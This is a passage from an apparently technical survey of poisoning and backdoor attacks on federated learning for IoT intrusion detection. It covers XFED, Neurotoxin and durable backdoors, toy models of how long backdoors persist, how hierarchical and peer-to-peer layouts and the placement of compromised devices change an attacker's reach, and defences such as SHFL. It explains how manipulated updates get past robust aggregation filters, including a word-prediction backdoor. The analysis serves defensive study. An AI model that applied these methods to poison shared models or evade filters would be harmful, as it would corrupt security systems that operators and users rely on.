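The evidence that these updates escape detection is weaker than the evidence that they do harm. Both experiments combined updates with an ordinary weighted average and judged stealth by how similar the updates looked, without running a filter that could reject them. Cai and colleagues point out that updates can also stand out by being unusually close to the global one, which might make the malicious models in Li and colleagues' test conspicuous.

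### XFED: no communication and no knowledge of the rule

Most of the quiet attacks so far require the attacker to gather information from several devices. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, April 2026) removes this requirement by having each compromised device work alone. The device has access to its own data, its training code and the global models it has received, but not to the server's rule or any other client's update.

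The device first computes an honest update and then adds a change in the opposite direction. It bases the size of this change on how much the global model has moved between recent rounds, which roughly indicates how much variation among updates the server has been accepting. The estimate uses medians so that a few unusual rounds don't distort it. The devices don't need to coordinate because the malware gives them all the same objective in advance.

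Mouri and colleagues tested six datasets, usually with 20% of clients compromised, and measured the damage as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training. On handwritten digits with 100 clients, the stronger of two versions of the attack lowered plain FedAvg's accuracy by 81.4 points from its normal 95.0%. Accuracy fell by 79.2 points with FLAME, which had removed the backdoor in the intrusion-detection tests. It fell by only 7.4 points with FLTrust, in which the server compares updates with one computed from its own small set of clean data.

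The dataset closest to IoT use came from the motion sensors in 30 people's phones, and the task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Each person was one client, and six of the 30 clients were compromised. FedAvg's accuracy fell by 60.1 percentage points from its normal 97.0%.

The paper also shows that the attack does less damage when the push is too small or too large. Against SignGuard, a filter that compares how many parameters each update raises and lowers, XFED did 23.5 points of damage with no allowance for variation between rounds, 81.2 with the default allowance, and 4.5 with an allowance 25 times larger. The last result fits the expected trade-off, because a very large push is easy to filter out. But the damage under FedAvg also dropped, from 81.4 points to 10, although FedAvg rejects nothing, and the paper does not explain why.

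XFED did not beat every older attack. Under plain FedAvg on the digits, Fang and colleagues' method reduced accuracy by 85.2 points, slightly more than XFED did, while ALIE reduced it by only 5.0. XFED's main advantage was against servers that filter updates. Some of the comparisons also need checking, because the results for a dataset of clothing images list nearly identical figures for three older attacks on two different neural networks, under four combining rules. This looks like a copying error, although it does not affect XFED's figures.

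### Which assumptions suit IoT hardware

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | Cooperation between compromised devices |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled update | Roughly how much weight its update has, which it can find by trial | None; one client is enough |
| Shift within the honest spread (ALIE) | Updates from a representative group of compromised clients | They pool their updates |
| Fitted to a known rule | The rule or a good guess, and the compromised clients' own models | They pool information and send matching updates |
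| Overheard updates | Readable updates from honest clients | None in principle |
| XFED | Its own data and recent global models | None |

The simplest attacks need little computing power, since scaling an update takes one multiplication per parameter. XFED needs ordinary local training plus some memory for past changes to the global model, and Mouri and colleagues found that keeping the last eight was enough. The model for the motion-sensor data has about 3,400 parameters, so eight stored changes take roughly 108 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Their digit network would need about 17 megabytes, which a home gateway could probably spare but a small microcontroller could not. These memory figures are estimates from published model sizes, since the experiments ran in simulation and not on IoT devices.

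The graph attacks need much more memory. Cai and colleagues' version builds a matrix with a row and a column for every trained parameter. For the digit model in the ALIE experiments, which had almost 80,000 parameters, the matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries and take up about 25 gigabytes. The device could not run the attack as described on its own, though an attacker could shrink the problem or send the data to a larger computer.

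Encryption is a bigger obstacle to overhearing. Any nearby receiver can pick up a client's radio signals, but if the client encrypts its update for the server, a neighbour gets only ciphertext. Neither Li and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues discuss this. Their assumption that updates can be overheard fits a badly configured network, or one in which devices exchange models with their neighbours anyway. Encryption with proper authentication also stops a variant that Baruch and colleagues mention, in which the attacker controls only the connection and alters updates in transit. It does not stop a compromised client, which has valid keys and sends its manipulated update over a protected link like any other client.

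Mouri and colleagues consider coordination unrealistic because an attacker controlling 20% of a million clients would have to keep 200,000 devices synchronised without a firewall noticing. The argument is less convincing for IoT, where malware such as Mirai already organises devices into networks that take orders from a central server. In a fleet of 100 gateways, the same share is only 20 devices, though taking over even that many may not be realistic. Pooling updates would still create extra traffic, because each compromised device would have to send a whole update to the attacker as well as to the federated learning server in every round.

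XFED avoids that traffic but needs regular access to the global model. Under its threat model, every compromised device receives the model in each round. Mouri and colleagues also simulated large systems in which only 1% of clients took part at a time, and reported heavy damage there too. A phone picked once in a hundred rounds in a real system of that kind would miss most of the model changes it needs to measure, while a gateway in a small fleet would receive almost all of them.

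## How averaging spreads the manipulation to honest devices

Suppose ten gateways with equal amounts of data train a shared model. For one of its parameters, nine gateways compute a change of +0.10. The tenth is compromised and sends −0.90. The server averages the ten changes:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.10 - 0.90}{10} = 0$$

All ten gateways get the parameter back unchanged because one device has cancelled the changes from the other nine. If it had sent −0.10 instead, the average would have been +0.08, which would have kept most of the honest progress. To cancel all of it, a single device has to send a change nine times the size of an honest one, or 99 times in a fleet of a hundred, which is why attackers scale their updates or take over more devices.

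After a cancelled round, the model works as well as before but has not improved, which also happens when training is nearly finished. An operator who saw the accuracy curve flatten could reasonably conclude that the model had converged.

### Honest devices continue from the poisoned model

Every client starts the next round from the latest global model. If the average that produced that model was manipulated, an honest gateway uses the poisoned model both to judge traffic and to compute its next update.

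This update honestly reflects how the poisoned model should change to fit the household's traffic better. If the manipulated parameter causes errors on that traffic, gradient descent moves it back. But if the traffic never triggers the affected behaviour, training does not correct the parameter, and the manipulation stays in the model.

Honest gateways probably do very little to correct the DÏoT backdoor. A model that has learned to accept Mirai's scanning packets makes mistakes only when such packets arrive, and a home without infected devices has no such packets to learn from. Homes with an infected device could even make the problem worse, because the model flags fewer attack packets and more of them may enter the next round's training data. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure this feedback loop.

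Data from honest devices can also help a backdoor survive. According to *Chameleon* (2023), images on these devices that carry the attacker's target label can reintroduce information about the backdoor into the model. The paper's attack exploits this by making its poisoned images more similar to those images.

### A toy model of persistence

A simple calculation illustrates how the attackers' push and the honest correction play out over many rounds. Let $d$ be the displacement, meaning how far a parameter lies from where honest training alone would have put it. Each round changes it as follows:

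$$d_{t+1} = (1-k)\,d_t + s\,a$$

Here $s$ is the attackers' share of the weight in the average, and $k$ is the share of the displacement that honest training corrects each round. The letter $a$ now stands for the push the attackers send, though it stood for their weight in the earlier formula for a shifted update.

With one compromised gateway in ten, $s$ is 0.1. This example uses a push of 1 and a $k$ of 0.2, meaning that honest training corrects a fifth of the displacement per round. The displacement is 0.1 after the first round, 0.18 after the second and 0.244 after the third. Its growth slows because the correction increases with the displacement. It levels off at 0.5, where the correction (0.2 × 0.5) equals the averaged push (0.1 × 1). Once the attack stops, the displacement shrinks by a fifth per round and takes 11 rounds to fall below 0.05.

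If honest data never triggers the affected behaviour, $k$ is 0, so the displacement grows by 0.1 in every round of the attack and stays in the model afterwards. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which honest training corrects 2% of the displacement per round. The attack lasts 20 rounds in all three.

| Share corrected per round ($k$) | Displacement when the attack stops | 10 rounds later | 100 rounds later |
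|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.66 | 1.36 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

General damage should resemble the case in the first row, because a model that errs on everyday inputs errs on nearly every honest device's data. A backdoor should be closer to the cases in the other two rows, because honest devices rarely or never encounter the inputs that trigger it. A weak correction also helps the attacker during the attack, because the same push then builds up a larger displacement.

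A value of exactly 0 is probably rare in real neural networks. The same parameters affect many behaviours, so honest training can damage a backdoor while adjusting them for unrelated reasons. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses its ability to do an old task while training on a new one.

Real backdoors also depend on many parameters at once, and they don't always fade smoothly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the success of their image backdoors dropped soon after a single injection and then rose again. They explain that the attacker trained in small steps and found a backdoored model close to the global one, but most nearby models did not contain the backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps and moved away from the backdoored model, but later training often brought the backdoor back.

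### General damage fades

Label-flipping experiments fit the prediction for general damage. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), malicious clients relabelled images of one class, but only during the first 75 rounds. The model recognised fewer images of that class during those rounds and recovered quickly afterwards. The final damage depended mainly on how many malicious clients the server selected in the last few rounds.

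*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern across eight types of model. Flipping labels in the middle of training generally had little effect on final accuracy, while flipping them at the end or throughout did more harm. Directly altering the weights was far more damaging, and without outlier detection three types of neural network did essentially no better than chance. The toy model's steady correction may not apply to a network after a large change has moved its weights too far from any that work.

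Damage that fades in later rounds can still be serious in DÏoT, because its gateways use each new global model immediately rather than waiting for the final round.

### Neurotoxin and the parameters nobody else changes

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) examines why backdoors disappear once the attacker leaves. Its explanation is that if honest training uses a parameter the attacker has changed, any later update may overwrite the attacker's value, so the chance that the value survives falls with every round.

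Their attack therefore avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. In each round, a few parameters receive most of the total change. The attacker can estimate which ones from the latest change to the global model and then place the backdoor in the others. In the toy model, this means choosing parameters with a small $k$. Avoiding too many parameters makes the backdoor hard to train, and the attack worked best when it avoided only a small percentage of them.

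The researchers measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds its accuracy stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. In their main tests, a network predicted the next word in Reddit posts, and the server capped the size of every update. When the trigger was one common word, an ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 122. The gap was smaller for a three-word trigger, at 78 and 123 rounds. Many honest users type a common word, so their updates quickly overwrite a backdoor that depends on it, unless the attacker has found parameters that those updates don't change.

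Neurotoxin also raised the backdoor's lifespan in a test with 100 devices per round, from 56 to 154 rounds. Only 150 of the 300,000 updates in that test came from compromised devices. Adding a little noise to the model shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13. The researchers suggest that noise hurts Neurotoxin more because it also changes the parameters that honest clients leave alone.

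The results of Bagdasaryan and colleagues point to the same mechanism. In their word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters belonged to individual words, and each client updated only those for words in its own data. A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase therefore stayed almost untouched, while one with a common phrase faded sooner. An attacker can thus make a backdoor last longer by using rare inputs, as well as by targeting parameters that honest clients change little.

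### How long newer backdoors last

Researchers have since designed backdoors to last. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, gave malicious clients different combinations of a trigger's parts so that the global model would learn a more complete pattern. *SPA* (2025) places the backdoor's features among those of the target class, so that learning the backdoor conflicts less with learning the ordinary task. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) instead makes the backdoor task as distinct as possible from the ordinary one.

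| Attack | How long it ran | Success after it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, Zhang and colleagues | 80 rounds, one device in each | Above 50% for 122 rounds |
| FCBA, Liu and colleagues | One scaled update from each malicious client | After 120 rounds: 99.5% on digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10, 57.8% on traffic signs |
| *SPA* | 100 rounds, three malicious clients selected at random | Above 90% for more than 900 rounds |
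| EDBA, *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | 400 rounds | High and stable for more than 1,000 rounds |

The results for SPA come from tests without a defence, while EDBA persisted on a server running FLAME. Both outlasted older attacks in the same tests, and in the EDBA experiment Neurotoxin declined gradually. *Chameleon* argued in 2023 that forgetting would eventually erase any backdoor once the attacker left. That may still be true, but erasure can now take more than a thousand rounds.

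The attacks in the table ran for different lengths of time, which affects how long their backdoors last. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested this effect on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. All the backdoors they compared had success rates between 90% and 98% right after the last injection. After 100 honest rounds, the backdoor from four attackers who each injected once retained 22.8 percentage points more than the backdoor from one attacker who injected once. One attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers' result. Extra poison can therefore make a backdoor last longer even when its success rate is already close to the maximum, much as each push in the toy model adds to the displacement.

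Lian and colleagues also reviewed nineteen earlier studies of backdoors planted by several clients. Twelve reported no period in which only honest clients trained, so their high success rates show what happens during an attack, not what remains afterwards. Their own version of Neurotoxin did not perform as well as an ordinary backdoor from a single attacker, although they caution that it may be weaker than the tuned original. Neurotoxin's advantage may not carry over to every task.

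The choice of threshold can also change whether a backdoor counts as gone. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies surveillance systems, counts the rounds until backdoor success settles below 25%, whereas Neurotoxin's lifespan ends at 50%. A backdoor that still worked 30% of the time would be gone by Neurotoxin's definition, even though a camera network that misses three in ten intruders with the right trigger still has a serious problem.

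These experiments used images and text, so the figures may not apply to network traffic. The length of a round also varies widely between systems. If a phone system completes 1,000 rounds a day, a backdoor that lasts 900 rounds is gone within a day. In a fleet of gateways that runs one round a night, the same backdoor would last almost two and a half years, and even the toy model's 11-round recovery would take 11 nights.

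### Attackers who return

A compromised device may also rejoin training before the last backdoor has faded. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) simulated this in a network where devices exchange models directly. A single attacker raised the backdoor's average success rate on honest devices above 50% within 80 rounds. The attacker stopped poisoning at round 100, and over the next 80 rounds the success rate fell by only 30 percentage points. It rose again quickly when the poisoning resumed.

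Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, give a formula for this contest. They consider a model that passes from one trainer to the next. A backdoor needs $\tau$ malicious steps to take hold and then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row. If each trainer is malicious with probability $p$ and honest with probability $q = 1-p$, an established backdoor stays active for an expected

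$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

steps. This can be a long time, because honest trainers need $\pi+1$ turns in a row to remove the backdoor and every malicious turn restarts the count.

In the researchers' experiments on CIFAR-10, a backdoor took hold after about 2 malicious steps and survived 27 honest ones. If a tenth of the trainers are malicious, the formula gives an active period of about 181 steps. Reinstalling the backdoor then takes 10 steps on average if honest training preserves the attackers' partial progress, and 100 if each honest step erases it. The backdoor would therefore be active between 64% and 95% of the time.

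These percentages are too pessimistic for FedAvg because they come from a setting where a malicious trainer changes the whole model without averaging. An attacker in a federation would need more steps or larger updates. But a backdoor that takes 2 steps to install takes 28 consecutive steps to remove, which explains why occasional participation can be enough for an attacker.

### Why accuracy can look normal

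A backdoor can survive because honest devices' data rarely contains its trigger, and ordinary tests usually miss it for the same reason. Suppose one in a thousand test inputs contains the trigger and the model gets all of those wrong. Accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation between rounds.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that large networks have spare capacity, so they can learn an additional behaviour without performing much worse on the main task. The usual quality measures cover only performance on the main task. In experiments by Seddik and colleagues where half the trainers were malicious, the backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time, while ordinary accuracy was about 80%. When they audited a tenth of the steps, the backdoor's success rate fell to 7% and ordinary accuracy was still about 80%.

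An attack can be harder to notice when the attacker participates only occasionally. In *STAIN-FL*, occasional poisoning lowered ordinary accuracy under FedAvg by an average of 1.66%, well below the 5% that the researchers treated as noticeable. Continuous poisoning lowered it by 7.51%. Since backdoors fade slowly, an attacker can stay inactive for many rounds and avoid the larger drop.

Some backdoors are easier to notice because they also reduce ordinary accuracy. When Chen and colleagues tested one on shopping records, the share of malicious clients that gave the backdoor a high success rate also made ordinary accuracy collapse. A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore a good reason to investigate, but normal accuracy is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

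### Devices that join late, drop out or keep an old model

A newly installed gateway starts by downloading the current global model, so it receives the full shift the attacker caused in that model, even if the attacker left before the gateway joined the fleet. Training on the gateway's own traffic may help correct the model later, but only if that traffic triggers the manipulated behaviour.

When honest devices drop out, the attackers' influence grows, because FedAvg weights each client by its share of the data held by that round's participants. If five of the nine honest gateways in the toy model go offline, the compromised one has a fifth of the weight instead of a tenth. Its push doubles, and the honest correction falls from 0.20 to about 0.18. The displacement then settles at about 1.1 instead of 0.5.

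Which gateways drop out also matters. If only two of ten homes have traffic that contradicts the backdoor, those two supply all the correction, and losing one roughly halves it.

Dropouts can hurt the attacker too, because a device running an attack that needs extra computation is more likely to miss the server's deadline. Chen and colleagues simulated devices of varying speed and reliability, with the server picking clients at random, and found that poisoned updates persisted less and backdoor success became unstable. On one tabular dataset, Neurotoxin did much worse than a backdoor based on rare inputs, which remained effective throughout.

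A device that misses later rounds keeps whatever model it last downloaded. If it downloaded that model before the attack, the model is clean but lacks later legitimate improvements. If it downloaded the model during the attack, the device stays poisoned after the others have recovered. In the toy model, a gateway that loses its connection at a displacement of 0.5 still has that displacement 11 rounds later, when the rest of the fleet is below 0.05.

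When this gateway reconnects, a server that requires every client to start from the current global model will replace the old copy, which ends the problem. If the server instead accepts late contributions and averages complete models, the old copy can bring the manipulation back. With a tenth of the weight, it adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the average, about as much as remained after 11 rounds of honest training. A late update that contains only the change from the old model would not reintroduce the displacement in this way, but it would correct an error that the other gateways may already have fixed.

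## What edge servers and peer-to-peer exchange change

With a single server, every client's update reaches the machine that builds the global model. An edge server, even one that is uncompromised and works correctly, combines the updates from its own devices and forwards one model, so the cloud does not receive individual updates. If one gateway in a district sends a manipulated update, the cloud gets a district average that differs slightly from the others. Unusual but legitimate traffic in a district could produce the same difference.

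### Averaging twice

The formulas for the three-level layout showed that plain averaging at both levels gives each client the same weight in a cloud round as one flat average would give it. The attacker therefore gains nothing in that round by choosing devices under one edge server rather than another.

Between cloud rounds, the compromised device's neighbours are worse off than they would be in a flat system. In a system of 11 edge servers with 11 devices each, all holding equal amounts of data, training might raise one parameter by 0.10 on every honest device while a single compromised device sends a change of −1.00. A flat system would average all 121 changes and give every device an increase of 0.091. With edge servers, the ten honest devices that share a server with the compromised one get no increase, and the other 110 get the full 0.10. Those ten devices keep training from the worse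 model until the next cloud round.

### Eleven edge servers with eleven devices each

The position of the compromised devices matters once a server uses a rule other than the average. The median, for example, is the middle value after sorting, so a minority of extreme values cannot move it far. Suppose the edge servers still average, but the cloud takes the median of the eleven models it receives. The attacker now controls 11 of the 121 devices, each of which sends −1.00.

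If all eleven compromised devices connect to one edge server, that server forwards −1.00 and the other ten servers forward +0.10. The cloud takes the median, +0.10, which completely removes the poisoned model's influence.

If each edge server has one compromised device, every edge average is (10 × 0.10 − 1.00) / 11 = 0. The cloud receives eleven zeros, whose median is 0, so the attacker has cancelled all the honest progress and the cloud has no clean model to use instead. Six compromised devices, each under a different server, would have been enough, because the median of six zeros and five values of +0.10 is also 0.

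The edge servers can use medians too. An attacker then needs six of the eleven devices under a server to control what that server forwards, and six of the eleven servers to control the result in the cloud. That takes 36 devices, or about 30% of the fleet. If the cloud received all 121 updates and took one median, the attacker would need 61 devices.

| Edge servers use | Cloud uses | Fewest compromised devices that can set the result freely |
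|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1, anywhere |
| Average | Median | 6, one under each of six servers |
| Median | Average | 6, all under one server |
| Median | Median | 36, six under each of six servers |
| No edge servers | Median of all 121 updates | 61, anywhere |

Each added layer of medians roughly halves the share of devices that a well-placed attacker needs to compromise. With three layers, where each median is taken over eleven inputs, 216 of 1,331 devices would be enough, or about 16%.

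These are worst cases for the defender. An attacker who took over 36 devices at random would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting six under each of six servers. To have a 50% chance of controlling the result, an attacker who took over devices at random would need about half the fleet, the same as against the flat median. But infections in real networks may not be random. If a housing company installs the same vulnerable camera in every home in a district, the compromised devices could easily end up under the same few edge servers.

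### What layers did in experiments

In *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024), Alqattan, Sun and colleagues compared layered systems with a single-server one. They trained image classifiers on 100 clients with uneven data. The three-level system had 20 regional edge servers with five clients each, and the four-level system added four more edge servers between the regional servers and the cloud. Every server used FedAvg, and 1, 5 or 10 of the clients were malicious.

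Untargeted attacks had little effect on the layered systems. When ten clients assigned random labels to their training images, the error rate on handwritten digits rose by 0.2%. Ten clients that reversed the signs of their models' parameters significantly damaged the single-server system but did less damage to the layered ones.

The researchers also tested malicious edge servers that reversed the signs of their models, and reported only 3% to 4% more errors on CIFAR-10 with ten such servers. Such a small effect is hard to believe if ten of the 20 servers were malicious, because the average of all the models would be close to zero. The charts label the server counts as percentages, and 10% would be only two servers, which fits the small effect much better.

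Backdoors succeeded most often in the four-level system, less often in the three-level one and least often with a single server. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

Alqattan and colleagues attribute the resistance to untargeted attacks to repeated averaging, which they say smooths out extreme updates. This is doubtful because an average of averages gives each client the same weight as before. The systems also differed in how much they trained. The cloud ran 20 rounds in each system, but the regional servers ran 40 rounds in the three-level system and 120 in the four-level one. Extra honest training could repair general damage while giving attackers more opportunities to plant a backdoor, which would account for both results. In a later thesis, *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems*, Alqattan (2025) likewise concludes that more frequent aggregation amplifies targeted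 attacks. Without a comparison with equal amounts of training, it is unclear how much the layers themselves contribute.

A second study, *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning* (Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues, 2025), examined whether the cloud could identify which edge servers had a problem. It combined four measures of how much models differ into a single score and applied it to the edge servers' models. The attacks were label flipping and sign reversal, with the attackers either concentrated in particular regions or spread across them. In the thesis version of the experiment, half of the clients or edge servers were malicious.

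The four-level system worked well against regional attacks but poorly against distributed ones, because the extra averaging blurred the difference between good and bad servers. This matches the 11-by-11 example, where the cloud could isolate one bad edge model but had no sound model for comparison when all eleven were slightly wrong. Uneven data made bad servers even harder to identify, since some honest servers also differed from one another. An attacker with far fewer than half the devices would presumably shift each edge average even less.

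Hierarchical federated learning did not protect an intrusion detector from label flipping. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small number of malicious participants reduced accuracy by 10.53%, from about 95%. Most of the damage fell on the classes whose labels the attackers had changed. The average drop therefore understates the harm to a security system, because an attacker would choose the classes that matter for the next intrusion. The researchers' own defence identified all the malicious participants and brought accuracy back to 95%.

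### Devices within reach of several edge servers

The coverage areas of edge servers often overlap. A device in an overlap can send its update to more than one server and so influence more than one edge model. In a 2024 study, Alqattan and colleagues found that backdoors were most successful when all the malicious clients were in the overlap between two regional servers.

In the 11-by-11 example, the overlap could also reduce the number of compromised devices an attacker needs from 36 to 18, if each device belonged to two of the six targeted servers.

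Some systems deliberately give extra weight to devices that can reach several edge servers. In FedMes, the edge servers do not exchange models during training, and devices in overlapping areas carry information from one server's area to the next. In a bachelor's thesis, *Robustness Against Untargeted Attacks of Multi-Server Federated Learning for Image Classification*, Mladenovic (2024) used a version that gives each device a weight of 1, 2 or 3 depending on how many servers it can reach. If an edge server has nine clients that reach only that server and one that reaches three, the one that reaches three gets 3/12 of the weight, or 25%, instead of the 10% it would get under equal weighting. It also gets extra weight at the other two servers.

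Mladenovic adapted six robust combining rules to this layout and tested them against an attack that keeps each manipulated update within the range of the honest ones. None of the six prevented the loss of accuracy, although the attackers made up at most 10% of the clients in a round. Mladenovic also points out in the thesis that each edge server has to prepare for all the attackers in the system, because they might all be under that server. If an operator expects up to ten compromised devices among 100, an edge server with 20 clients must assume that half of them could be compromised, which is more than most rules can handle.

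### SHFL and SHIELD

An honest edge server is the last place where anyone can inspect a single device's update, so defences for layered systems do much of their filtering there. In SHFL, the framework from Tavallaie and colleagues, each edge server measures how far each client's model lies from the current global model, removes the most distant ones and picks clients at random from the rest. With ten clients and an estimate of three attackers, for example, it removes three and picks three of the other seven. The cloud then gives more weight to edge models that lie close to the global model or come from more data, and gives suspicious ones a small minimum weight.

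The researchers tested SHFL with 100 simulated IoT devices under ten edge servers. In the stronger of two attacks, the compromised devices trained their models to make more errors and then scaled them to look normal in size. In the weaker one, they gave their training data random labels. The table shows the highest accuracy reached in 100 rounds when the data was uneven. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several models instead of one.

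| Data and attack | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | SHFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 10 devices with manipulated models | 88% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 devices with manipulated models | 50% | 11% | 10% | 31% | 49% |
| Digits, 40 devices with random labels | 88% | 75% | 75% | 47% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 40 devices with random labels | 50% | 31% | 26% | 31% | 38% |

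SHFL clearly did best here, but these are peak values, and a model that reached 78% in one round may have done worse in the next. Filtering can also lower accuracy when the attack is weak. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with 30 label-flipping devices, SHFL reached only 41%, compared with 49% for plain FedAvg, and the researchers suggest that it had excluded some honest clients. SHFL's reported accuracy of 97% on clothing images under label flipping looks wrong, because the same network reached only 88% without any attack.

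The cloud's weighting can take time to work. In one logged run, two of the ten edge servers had an attacker among their clients. In the first round, the cloud gave the models from those two servers weights of about 1.7 and the other eight about 0.8, which roughly doubled the attackers' relative influence. It still favoured the two models in the second round, though by less, and both weights fell to the minimum of 0.1 only in the third. Two such rounds can do harm if gateways put each new model into use immediately.

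SHFL also needs an estimate of how many attackers each edge server has, and an overall figure is a poor guide to that number. If ten attackers are spread at random over ten servers with ten clients each, the chance that every server has exactly one is less than 0.1%. Otherwise, at least one server has two or more, and a filter that removes only one client per server lets the other attackers through.

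A cleverer attacker could exploit the distance measure. In one of the eavesdropping experiments, the malicious models were closer to the global model than the honest ones. SHFL would probably keep such models and might give their edge server extra weight.

According to *SHIELD* (Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues, 2025), existing robust rules fail in layered systems because they were designed for a set of clients and one server. The paper's method, also called SHIELD, reportedly defends layered systems against several attacks with a negligible effect on normal performance. Siriwardhana's doctoral thesis, *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*, describes a layered defence in more detail. The edge server groups similar updates into clusters, filters out outliers and combines the updates within each cluster. The cloud then selects the best cluster to build the global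 model. This should preserve some of the information that a single edge average destroys, since the cloud can choose between groups of similar devices.

The cloud may also be able to use edge models to identify individual malicious devices. *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, a thesis from York University, trains a neural network to recognise which edge servers' models contain malicious contributions, then scores each client by how often it appears in a flagged group. This should work well if clients move between groups, as phones and vehicles do. A gateway that stays connected to the same edge server for years always appears with the same neighbours, so it would get the same score as them.

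### Exchange without a server

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, have each honest device combine its neighbours' models with its own by this rule:

$$\theta_i^{+}=w_{ii}\,\theta_i+\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\theta_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\max(d_i,d_j)}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is device $i$'s model after local training, the sum runs over its neighbours $j$, and $d_i$ is the number of neighbours. The device's own model gets the remaining weight $w_{ii}$, so the weights add up to one.

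Suppose the devices form a ring, and each one averages its own model equally with those of its two neighbours. One compromised device sends a value of 1 for some parameter in every round, and all the others start at 0. Ignoring local training, its two neighbours have a value of 0.33 after the first exchange. After the third, they have 0.52, the devices two steps away have 0.19, and those three steps away have 0.04. Devices further away still have 0. A server averaging 50 equally weighted clients would have moved all of them to 0.02 in the first round.

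In peer-to-peer exchange, a compromised device affects nearby devices much more strongly than distant ones, which the manipulation reaches later. Honest devices spread the manipulation because each passes on a model that already includes part of it. If local training corrects the error along the way, the manipulation may fade before it gets far. Gabrielli and Tolomei observed this in a ring network, where a backdoor survived for only a few steps from its source.

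No device receives models from the whole network, so compromised devices can be a small minority overall and still be a majority among one device's neighbours. An honest device on a ring with two compromised neighbours takes two thirds of its new model from the attacker, even if every other device in the network is honest.

### How position governs reach

Which clients the attacker controls can matter a lot in a peer-to-peer network, but it doesn't matter with one central server, because the poisoned average reaches everyone in a single round. Under the rule above, the weights that all devices give to any one model also add up to one. For a compromised device's model, the share of this total that comes from the device itself or from other compromised devices is wasted. Attackers close together therefore reach fewer honest devices than the same number spread out.

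Gabrielli and Tolomei measured the effect in simulated networks of 50 devices, five of them compromised. The devices trained for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had about the same number of links but different shapes. The compromised devices either added a fixed disturbance to their models or planted a backdoor by poisoning a fifth of their training data. The table compares random positions for the compromised devices with the most damaging positions the researchers tried.

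| Shape of the network | Accuracy lost, random positions | Accuracy lost, worst positions | Backdoor success, random positions | Backdoor success, worst positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected core with a sparse periphery | 13.1 points | 20.8 points | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 points | 20.5 points | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Loosely linked communities | 16.1 points | 21.3 points | 27.2% | 64.7% |
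| Links between devices that are physically close | 15.2 points | 20.8 points | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Small groups joined in a ring | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.6% |
| Small groups with more links between them | 19.8 points | 20.9 points | 41.4% | 46.0% |

The position of compromised devices mattered most for backdoor attacks in networks with a core or hubs, where it could triple the success rate. It mattered much less in networks of similar small groups, because almost all positions there are about equally good for an attacker. Even with random positions, compromising a tenth of the devices lowered the honest devices' accuracy by at least 13 percentage points.

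IoT devices that communicate by short-range radio probably most resemble the network in which links depend on physical distance. In that network, the backdoor succeeded 29.3% of the time when the attacker took over the best-connected devices, slightly less often than with random positions. In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a different attack, in which five compromised devices out of 25 altered their training images to increase the model's error. In a network based on distance, the honest devices' accuracy fell to 34.3% when the attackers held the most central positions, 21.4% when they held random ones and 20.6% when they were far apart. The most central devices tended to be neighbours, so they mostly poisoned the same part of the network.

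The position of compromised devices in the network can also determine whether a defence appears to work. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, a rule under which a device accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the device's own. They first copied the networks and attacker positions from BALANCE's original evaluation, with four of 20 devices compromised. The backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time in a random network and 16.0% on a ring. When they moved the four compromised devices to more damaging positions and changed nothing else, success rose to 99.8% and 82.4%, respectively. In some cases, BALANCE did worse than plain averaging, perhaps because it rejected models from uncompromised devices that would have diluted the backdoor.

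These worst cases require an attacker who knows every link in the network and can choose which devices to take over. IoT malware usually takes whatever devices it can infect, so the results for random positions are probably closer to ordinary attacks. Malware that spreads from each device to its neighbours would tend to produce clusters of compromised devices, which do less damage across the network but can surround the honest devices among them.

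The attack also depends on the links staying as they were when the attacker chose the devices. Piaseczny and colleagues simulated networks in which devices and links failed after that choice. In the distance-based network, final accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many, so the attack did less damage. In the network with hubs, randomly chosen devices did the most damage once failures became more common, because losing a few links could cut a carefully chosen device off from much of the network.

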